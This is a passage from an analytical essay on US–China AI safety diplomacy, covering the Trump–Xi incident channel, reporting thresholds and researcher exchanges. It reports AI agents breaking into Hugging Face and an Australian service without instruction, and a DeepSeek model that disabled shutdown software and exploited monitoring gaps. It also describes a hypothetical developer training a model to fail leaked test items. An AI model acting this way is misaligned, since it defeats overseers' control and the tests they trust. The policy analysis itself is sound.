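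People who regard the controls as an obstacle think Beijing sees them as confirmation that the United States wants to keep China second. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain, and each Huawei chip that replaces an Nvidia chip reduces American influence over what happens next.

It may also make any later agreement harder to verify. If the two countries agree to limit training, inspectors will need to know roughly how many chips each side has and where they are. Nvidia knows a lot about the chips it sells, while the United States knows much less about Huawei's. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and something similar might help to check an agreement. However, the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 because it feared that American chips could report their location,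 so Beijing would probably not accept monitoring by an American supplier.

The events of November count against the stronger claim that controls make talks impossible. Washington published its new rule on the day Trump left on the trip during which he would meet Xi, so it evidently thought it could tighten the controls and negotiate in the same week. This was easier because the two governments leave chip controls out of their talks on AI. The timing doesn't show how frank those talks can be. Officials may exchange warnings about accidents while each side conceals how much compute it has, and that concealment would make a limit on new models unworkable.

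The research dialogue that Huang asked for depends less on chips than either camp's argument might suggest. Two scientists can compare ways of isolating an AI agent even if one of them is not allowed to buy an H200. Export controls affect them mainly by creating suspicion and restricting what people may share. The November rule removed one barrier to sharing by abolishing a category created in January 2025 to control the export of some models' weights. This changed little in practice, because the Trump administration had said it would not enforce that control.

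### What an interest proves

Huang had a financial interest in the Chinese market. In August 2025 he estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year. That is about 12% of the company's data-centre sales at their current rate of roughly $430 billion a year, and the Chinese market has probably grown since he made the estimate.

In the short run, though, China matters less to Nvidia's profits than this implies. Kress told investors in November that Nvidia's chips were running at full capacity at every cloud company it supplies, according to Eastmoney, and management expected demand to keep exceeding supply. While that lasts, selling chips to China mostly means selling fewer to other customers. Nvidia's long-run interest in China is more important, because programmers who learn on its software tend to stay with it, and a generation of Chinese developers trained on Huawei's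 could later spread that system to other countries.

It is also unclear how much a safety dialogue would help Nvidia's sales. Huang got permission to sell the H200 without one. He might have hoped that friendlier relations would persuade Beijing to let its companies buy the chips, but if sales were his only aim, talking to Trump had already worked better than calling for cooperation on safety.

A person's interest in an outcome affects how much weight their word should get. As an invented example, suppose Huang would recommend dialogue with a probability of 0.9 if it made AI safer and 0.8 if it did not, because dialogue suits Nvidia either way. His recommendation should then multiply a listener's odds that dialogue works by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, which would move someone who began at 50% to 53%. If an expert with nothing to gain would recommend it with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the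 same listener would move to 90%. Warren's charge, if entirely right, would therefore remove most of the support that Huang's authority gave the case for dialogue, but it would not refute the reasons for dialogue.

Readers can check those reasons without trusting Huang. An escaped agent in one country may attack computers in another, and Amodei, who wants to keep advanced chips from China, also wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety. Amodei has his own interests, since a weaker Moonshot would be good for Anthropic. But his interests and Huang's conflict on chip sales, so their partial agreement on talking to China is stronger evidence than either man's opinion alone.

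Huang often asked people to take his word on matters of fact. His figures for Huawei's production were too high, and he wrongly denied that anyone was diverting chips. Both errors supported the case for selling more chips to China. They may have been honest mistakes, of the kind people make when an answer suits them, but they are a reason to discount his other claims about Chinese compute until somebody else confirms them.

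### Whether Nvidia has repeated the call

Kress ran Nvidia for eleven days, too short a time to settle the company's position on China. Her main public appearance was the 17 November earnings call, and Eastmoney's summary of its main points includes nothing about working with Chinese developers on safety. She did promote the kind of safety Huang had been recommending, through Nvidia's new Open Agent Safety Platform. The platform includes OpenShell, which limits the files and tools an agent can reach, and Sentry, which monitors agents from a separate chip and can stop one within milliseconds. One of the partners she named was Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. This is loosely a form of safety cooperation with a Chinese company, but Lenovo is not one of the developers whose models worry US officials, and Nvidia would have wanted its business anyway.

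Huang has sounded different since his return. In his written statement to the Senate, he said that "America must win the global AI competition." He still argued that open models help researchers examine and improve the safety of AI, and that the world should build on American technology. He described China as a country that wants restricted chips and may use underhand methods to get them. He did not mention the dialogue with China that he had recommended in April and October.

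Huang did not ask the Senate to support research dialogue, although senators could have acted on such a request. This doesn't prove that his earlier call was insincere, because a witness whom senators are questioning about a suspected Chinese spy has every reason not to recommend more contact with China, however sincerely he believes in it. In December, Nvidia most urgently needed to reassure Congress, and Huang's message again suited the company's interest. He has not withdrawn the call, but he is poorly placed to renew it for now.

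The affair has also damaged the idea in a more practical way. Intelligence services look for the kind of informal contacts that Huang held up as an example in London, whatever the investigators conclude about Alice Huang. American scientists who want to talk to Chinese colleagues will now have to explain to their employers, and perhaps to Congress, whom they are meeting and why. That would be easier if the US government had approved the meetings.

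## The incident channel agreed by Trump and Xi

Less than three weeks before Huang called in London for more dialogue with China, Trump and Xi had approved the incident channel and a series of official talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. Huang was at the summits in Beijing in May and in Washington in September that produced these agreements, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has explained how the channel will work, and it is unclear whether they held the SI Dialogue session that both had promised for November.

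### Two years without official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. They discussed its risks and how the world should govern it, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was easy to make because neither side is likely to want a computer to start a nuclear war, and neither can check whether the other keeps it. But it showed that the two leaders could agree on something about AI during a dispute over chips.

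The second Trump administration never scheduled another round of talks. In September 2026, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. On 13 May, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, Scott Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the earlier attempts had ended in failure, though he thought the next one could go differently.

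### What the leaders agreed in Beijing

It is unclear how much Trump and Xi agreed about AI on that visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Trump told an interviewer on the way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

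Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the economic negotiations, was more specific. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, so the two governments could pursue this aim without discussing how their own spies and armies use AI. But criminals can also download open-weight models, and two months later Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3. To achieve Bessent's aim, the protocol would have had to address such releases.

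Bessent also said the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American values into its AI and spread the results around the world. Fudan University's analysts took this as an attempt to write the global rules, and considered chip sales the most practical test of either side's sincerity. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the race, after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. The two explanations contradict each other, but both were politically convenient because each government could tell its own public that the other had more need to talk.

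American senators disagreed about the idea in May. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two countries needed some dialogue about the limits of the technology. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that Beijing was trustworthy and said, "I don't see the path right now."

### The proposal of 20 September

The incident channel began as an American proposal. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent proposed what he called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent argued that more transparency between the top two AI powers was important, as in any cross-border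 activity.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had sought to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue. Leaving them out made agreement possible within a week, but it also meant that China got only the channel in return.

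The Americans may have wanted a broader agreement. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that they intended to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This would have involved the people who see an incident first, but neither government mentioned the proposal when they announced the agreement.

Chinese officials were guarded about the talks, which Li called "not bad". The official account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and Stanciuc notes that Beijing did not address the American proposal. On 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, 新京报 (2026) reported. So Beijing was treating the Manhattan meeting as the start of a series, which probably explains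 why both governments later promised a "next exchange" in November.

It also means that trade negotiators were running the AI talks. They had met for eight rounds, knew each other and had direct access to their presidents, which helps when a summit is four days away. But they don't test AI models or investigate break-ins, so people who do will have to fill in the details.

### One agreement, two texts

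Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

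| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The two names arose because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and proposed replacing it. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson was noncommittal, saying that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, as the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported. China continued to write "AI", apparently accepting the American use of the new term without agreeing to adopt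 it.

The difference matters because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost everything. Read literally, the American text would not cover OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which did not meet that definition. Nobody seems to intend this, since Bessent uses "SI" for the models that companies are building now, and the two texts otherwise match almost word for word. But the two governments will have to be more careful when they define which incidents to report.

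The difference between "by" and "in" November matters even less, although "by" would allow an earlier meeting. More importantly, each text has only one sentence on the channel and doesn't explain how it will operate. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It is not clear which of the two lines officials would use if an AI agent attacked a military network.

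At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September, a journalist suggested that Beijing had adopted the American approach. China had favoured broad international cooperation on AI, including ethical rules and human control, whereas Washington wanted cooperation limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to communicate with the United States through the government dialogue, according to the Russian agency Sputnik (2026). He did not say whether China was changing its position. The same day, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to a headline in The Express Tribune (2026).

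The journalist was right about the channel, which closely resembles Bessent's proposal. But China gave up little by accepting it, because China can still promote its broader plans at the United Nations.

### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, two days before Huang resigned, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. Such testing could prevent some incidents, whereas the channel is only for reporting them. Officials would therefore discuss some of what Huang wanted researchers to discuss.

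This was an American agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these areas of work. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke more generally at the same dinner about cooperation in trade, technology and culture.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI differ considerably.

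The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

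In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent made the largest claim. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first promise is broader, since it would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the second might cover little more than the start of a war. Either would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account contains no such pledge, though Xi's remark about human control is compatible with one. For now, it is safer to treat the pledge as the American account of the conversation.

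It is unclear whether officials held the promised session of the dialogue. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a date for it, and none of the three accounts mentions one. Officials may have met privately while the leaders were in Shenzhen. By contrast, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the date of the new Board of Trade's first meeting, 13 November, and said that a working group on agriculture would follow.

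At the start of December, the two governments had an agreement to build a channel, general statements about human control and an American account of a military pledge. They have not published any decisions from the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Trump's position

Trump's statements about AI risk have varied. In May he spoke of possibly working with China on guardrails. In September he resisted calls to slow AI down because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up, Sedensky reported. At the summit that month he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi stressed human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).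 In Shenzhen Trump favoured minimum guardrails, and on the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

Trump's position is more consistent than it seems. He opposes rules that would hold back American companies but accepts arrangements with China that don't. A channel for exchanging warnings puts almost no burden on the companies, so he can support it while thinking Amodei's fears are exaggerated.

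But Trump's position may limit how well the channel works. Washington can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident, and a company may prefer to keep an embarrassing one quiet. The obvious remedy is to require companies by law to report serious incidents to the federal government within hours. That would be a regulation, though a light one, and Trump would have to decide whether it counts as a minimum guardrail.

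### What a working channel needs

The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns in a paper that two powers that deeply distrust each other could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation. The channel is meant to reduce that danger. For example, engineers at a Chinese electricity company might find an intruder in their network and trace it to servers in the United States. The intruder could be an American intelligence operation or an AI agent that escaped from a test. The engineers would see much the same thing in either case, and their government might have only hours to decide how to respond.

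To help in that situation, the channel would need at least four things that the governments have not made public.

The first is a threshold for deciding which incidents to report. Without one, each side will report what suits it, and a lack of reports won't show that there were no incidents.

The channel also needs named staff on duty day and night. They must understand a technical report and have the authority to send one without waiting a week for other departments to approve it.

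The staff need an agreed message format. A useful warning would state what the system did, when it started, which internet addresses it is using and whether its developer can stop it. The addresses are especially valuable because the other side can block them at once. A fixed format would also limit what the sender reveals, since nobody would have to describe the model's inner workings.

Finally, the two sides need to agree on how to respond to a warning. The recipient might promise to acknowledge it within an hour, preserve its records of the attack, refrain from retaliating while both sides investigate, and keep the warning confidential. If Beijing used American warnings to embarrass OpenAI, Washington would soon stop sending them.

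Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could hinder even that, according to EconoTimes. Distrust is a problem because a government could protect itself by using the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

How much a warning is worth depends heavily on when it arrives. Suppose Chinese officials who find the intruder think there is a 30% chance that it is an accident and a 70% chance that it is an attack. All the numbers here are invented. If they complain first, Washington will probably call it an accident whatever the truth. Say it would do so with a probability of 0.9 if it really was an accident and 0.6 if it was an attack. The chance of an accident, given that reply, is then

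(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%.

The reply has barely changed their minds. Now suppose instead that Washington warns them before they have noticed anything. A government that had let an agent escape might do this half the time, while an attacker would almost never do it, because the warning would ruin the attack. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the chance of an accident becomes

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 91%.

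An early warning can therefore be convincing even between governments that don't trust each other. But early warnings require a threshold low enough to apply before anyone knows how bad the damage is, and they require companies to tell their government quickly.

### Would Washington have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The channel did not exist in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If it had, Washington would have had to warn Beijing under one possible threshold for warnings but not under another.

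One possible threshold, based on Bessent's wording in September, would require a report when an incident could affect national security. He did not say whose security he meant, but a warning is most useful when the recipient's is at risk. By that standard, Washington probably would not have had to report the break-in, because an American company's agents had attacked another American company and done little damage. A cautious official could still have argued for a warning, because Chinese developers distribute their models through Hugging Face. If the agents had tampered with those files, Chinese users could have downloaded the altered versions. The word "could" leaves officials much discretion, and they are usually reluctant to tell a rival about an embarrassing domestic incident.

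The other threshold, loss of control, would require a report whenever an AI system enters computers outside its developer's control without a person telling it to, however small the damage. Washington would clearly have had to report the break-in under this rule, since nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the duty could have begun only when OpenAI informed the government.

Other cases show the weaknesses of both. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The third case below is hypothetical.

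| Incident | National-security threshold | Loss-of-control threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably no report | Report |
| An OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian service | Probably no report | Report, if nobody told it to |
| Criminals use a downloaded model to shut down a country's hospitals | Report | No report |

The loss-of-control threshold is better at catching accidents early, and it leaves less to the sender's discretion. It would also produce more reports, since Amodei has said Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. Beijing would learn something from each report about what unreleased American models can do. American intelligence agencies would presumably object to that, and Chinese agencies to reports going the other way.

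However, it would miss deliberate misuse, which was Bessent's main concern in May. The two governments could combine the rules and report an incident that meets either one. They would still have to decide which of them should report an incident when criminals in a third country run an open-weight model. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. If the criminals in the last row used Kimi K3, Beijing could reasonably answer that neither it nor Moonshot knew what the criminals were doing.

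In his November interview, Bessent said that people were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. AsiaOne's report of the interview does not mention Washington raising these attacks through the channel.

### The comparison with Cold War hotlines

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is helpful, especially if it includes contacts other than the hotline.

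The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link that carried written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters. During the Six-Day War in 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that the Soviets would know this before they saw the planes and drew their own conclusions. An early warning about an escaped AI agent would likewise explain the incident before the other government drew its own conclusions.

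The hotline came with no rule about when either side had to use it. The two countries added one in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres in both capitals with permanent staff and standard message formats. It took them 24 years to get from the hotline to something like a complete system. It would be unreasonable to call the AI channel a failure for lacking these things after two months, although AI is changing much faster than missiles did.

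Some differences between AI agents and nuclear weapons make the AI channel harder to run. Governments owned and guarded the warheads, so they usually knew quickly when something went wrong with one. Companies own the AI agents, so governments may find out later. An intrusion into a network is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion and can go unnoticed for weeks. Agents can also do a great deal before an official can report an incident.

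The United States and China have a poor record with crisis lines, too. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the American ambassador struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The equipment was working both times, so an agreed response should include at least a promise to answer.

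LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to react, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1971 agreement could set its threshold in one sentence because everyone knew what a nuclear detonation was, but nobody has an equally clear definition of an AI agent out of control. Bessent and He can agree that they need a definition, but they will have to consult people who have watched such agents at work to write it.

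## What American and Chinese researchers could share

Huang wanted American and Chinese AI researchers to talk to each other directly. Such talks would be useful only if researchers in China work on the same dangers. Many now do, although until recently Chinese companies told outsiders very little about their work on them.

### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety-test results for only 31, or 3.6%, and for just nine by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested others privately. Many of the 857 were probably small models or minor variants, so the count may make Chinese practice look worse than it is for the most capable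 models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a better guide to those. Seven experts, one of them from Beijing, graded nine developers on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using evidence up to 3 June.

| Developer | Home country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 |
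| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that explains what dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three failed the index's section on risk assessment. The reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the most serious dangers entirely to government guidance. The Americans would have more to show at a meeting, but the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

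Chinese developers have taken more care over safety since the summer. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page account of the tests on its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its latest model closed. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released its weights in stages, but Epoch AI could still use the model to develop attacks on Firefox.

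DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. In October a Chinese safety group published tests of DeepSeek's latest model, perhaps as part of the same work. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. American researchers look for the same behaviour in their own models, so the two sides could compare specific findings.

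### Chinese institutes and regulators

Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a voluntary safety commitment in 2024 under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. They renewed it in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was absent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. None of the Chinese companies that had joined the 2024 international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them by then, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

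CAICT also tests models and invites companies to register for its evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published test results and a plan for managing frontier risks, which it worked on with Concordia AI. Concordia is a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and appears in nearly every exchange between the two countries. It counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so they can talk fairly freely about methods but cannot delay a company's release.

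In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It gives foreign institutes an organization to contact, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little public information about the association existed.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says Chinese regulators still focus largely on information security and on keeping politically sensitive content within state rules. It adds that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority. Several people at the conference blamed American chip controls for leaving the labs with less compute for testing. That may be true, but the labs don't need more chips to publish safety frameworks.

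In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations, which are confident false answers. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader. It is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the second version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Thorbecke reports that the third version, from September 2026, explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI.

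Chinese institutions disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. One large state-affiliated think tank gave it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. American researchers would therefore find more Chinese institutions willing to compare defences against hackers than to discuss loss of control.

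### The exchanges that already exist

Huang told Patel in April that contact between American and Chinese researchers was "glaringly missing". This is wrong for universities, though he had a better case about the companies that build frontier models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers in any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has also been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author.

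The best-known track-two dialogue is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a statement with five red lines. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about what it might do. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from Western universities, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan from Chinese ones. In Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and called for research into verification.

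Two months later, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the scientists influenced this. The red lines have not become rules, partly because nobody has turned them into something a tester can measure.

Singapore has hosted a larger exchange twice, in April 2025 and May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, the companies whose open-weight models worry Washington most.

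The organisers circulated a draft, collected comments and kept the points on which most contributors agreed, but the contributors did not sign an agreement. The first edition sorted safety research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. The second added society's ability to withstand failures, because misuse and accidents had grown despite efforts to prevent them. It also called for work on open-weight models, on models that detect when they are being tested, and on clear definitions of red lines, which scientists still regarded as unfinished research two years after the Beijing statement.

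A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should always be able to interrupt it. An OpenAI employee was among the contributors, yet OpenAI's poorly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face the same month the consensus appeared. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This limits what a research dialogue can achieve, because a company that knows how to isolate an agent may still not do it properly.

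The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, surveys the evidence without recommending policy. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the first version in 2024. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report gives American and Chinese officials a common set of facts to start from, though neither government has to act on them.

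The same people are involved in several of these efforts. Ng also helped coordinate the Singapore report, Singer and Bengio co-wrote the Bucknall paper, and Yao, Xue and Zhang sat on Singapore's steering committee. People who have met many times can speak frankly, which is valuable. But statements from overlapping groups are weaker evidence of a broad consensus than the same number from separate groups would be, and the exchange would suffer badly if a few of these people lost their visas or their governments' trust.

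The closest thing to what Huang had been asking for since April was a visit in October 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that a Concordia delegation went to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters that month and briefed technical staff on China's approach to safety. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. Concordia can explain what Chinese developers think, but it does not build frontier models and cannot speak on those developers' behalf.

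### Why safety research can be risky to share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which cooperation on safety could go wrong.

Cooperation on AI safety could make AI more powerful everywhere. For example, developers introduced training on human ratings partly to make models behave better, and it also made them more useful. Cooperation could also help the leading country's rival in particular, which the leading country would mind more. It could reveal secrets unrelated to AI, because studying how a model might attack an electricity grid requires knowing the grid's weaknesses. A participant could also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

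They then apply these risks to four areas of research and judge verification and protocols easier for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | What researchers would work on | Main danger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm claims about a model or data centre | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance | Lower |
| Protocols | Common procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident | One country shapes the standard to suit itself | Lower |
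| Infrastructure | Shared software and computers for safety research | Participants reuse them to build stronger models | Higher |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability | Higher |

Protocols rank well because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. This also limits their value, since two laboratories learn less from agreeing on a common procedure than from comparing unpublished results. The ranking considers only the risks, and the paper leaves the benefits of each area to later work. All of its authors work at Western institutions. Chinese researchers might rank verification lower, because it could involve foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

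Huang's favourite subjects, containment and monitoring, are hard to place in the ranking. Bucknall and colleagues put systems for supervising AI under infrastructure, but they think rivals can jointly evaluate such systems without the risks of jointly testing the models themselves. This seems right, because a method for stopping an agent from leaving a test environment reveals little about the agent's training. It could still help a competitor sell agents to cautious customers.

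Giving a safety device to a rival has a good precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could fire a missile on his own, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Advice on isolating AI agents can similarly protect the country that shares it without revealing how its AI systems work, but an AI company can also profit from the advice.

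Researchers also have to consider the law. American academics may have to check whether their partners are on sanctions lists and whether their subject is on the list of controlled technologies. China introduced its own AI export controls this autumn, and the October issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* argued that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models. A scientist in either country might reasonably want legal advice before sending an unpublished method abroad.

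### Sharing a test without sharing its questions

Evaluations are among the harder things to share, but some parts of a test are much safer to share than others. Suppose an American laboratory has a hypothetical test made of 100 published security fixes. A model passes an item if it can use the fix to attack a computer that has not yet installed it. Suppose American and Chinese developers agree to delay any model that passes more than 30 items.

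The method is a set of instructions covering how to seal off the test computers, how long the model may work on each item, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a successful attack. A Chinese laboratory could use them to learn how to build its own hacking test, but it would learn very little about how to hack.

The questions are the 100 fixes themselves. Suppose a model can really pass 40 of them, so its developer should delay it, but the developer has obtained 50 of the questions in advance. It could train the model to fail those 50. The model would then pass only about 20 of the remaining 50, and

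0 + 20 = 20,

which is below the limit. The opposite can happen by accident. If the 50 questions and their solutions end up in the training data, the model may pass all of them and score 50 + 20 = 70, which makes it look far more dangerous than it is. Either way, the score no longer measures the model's ability.

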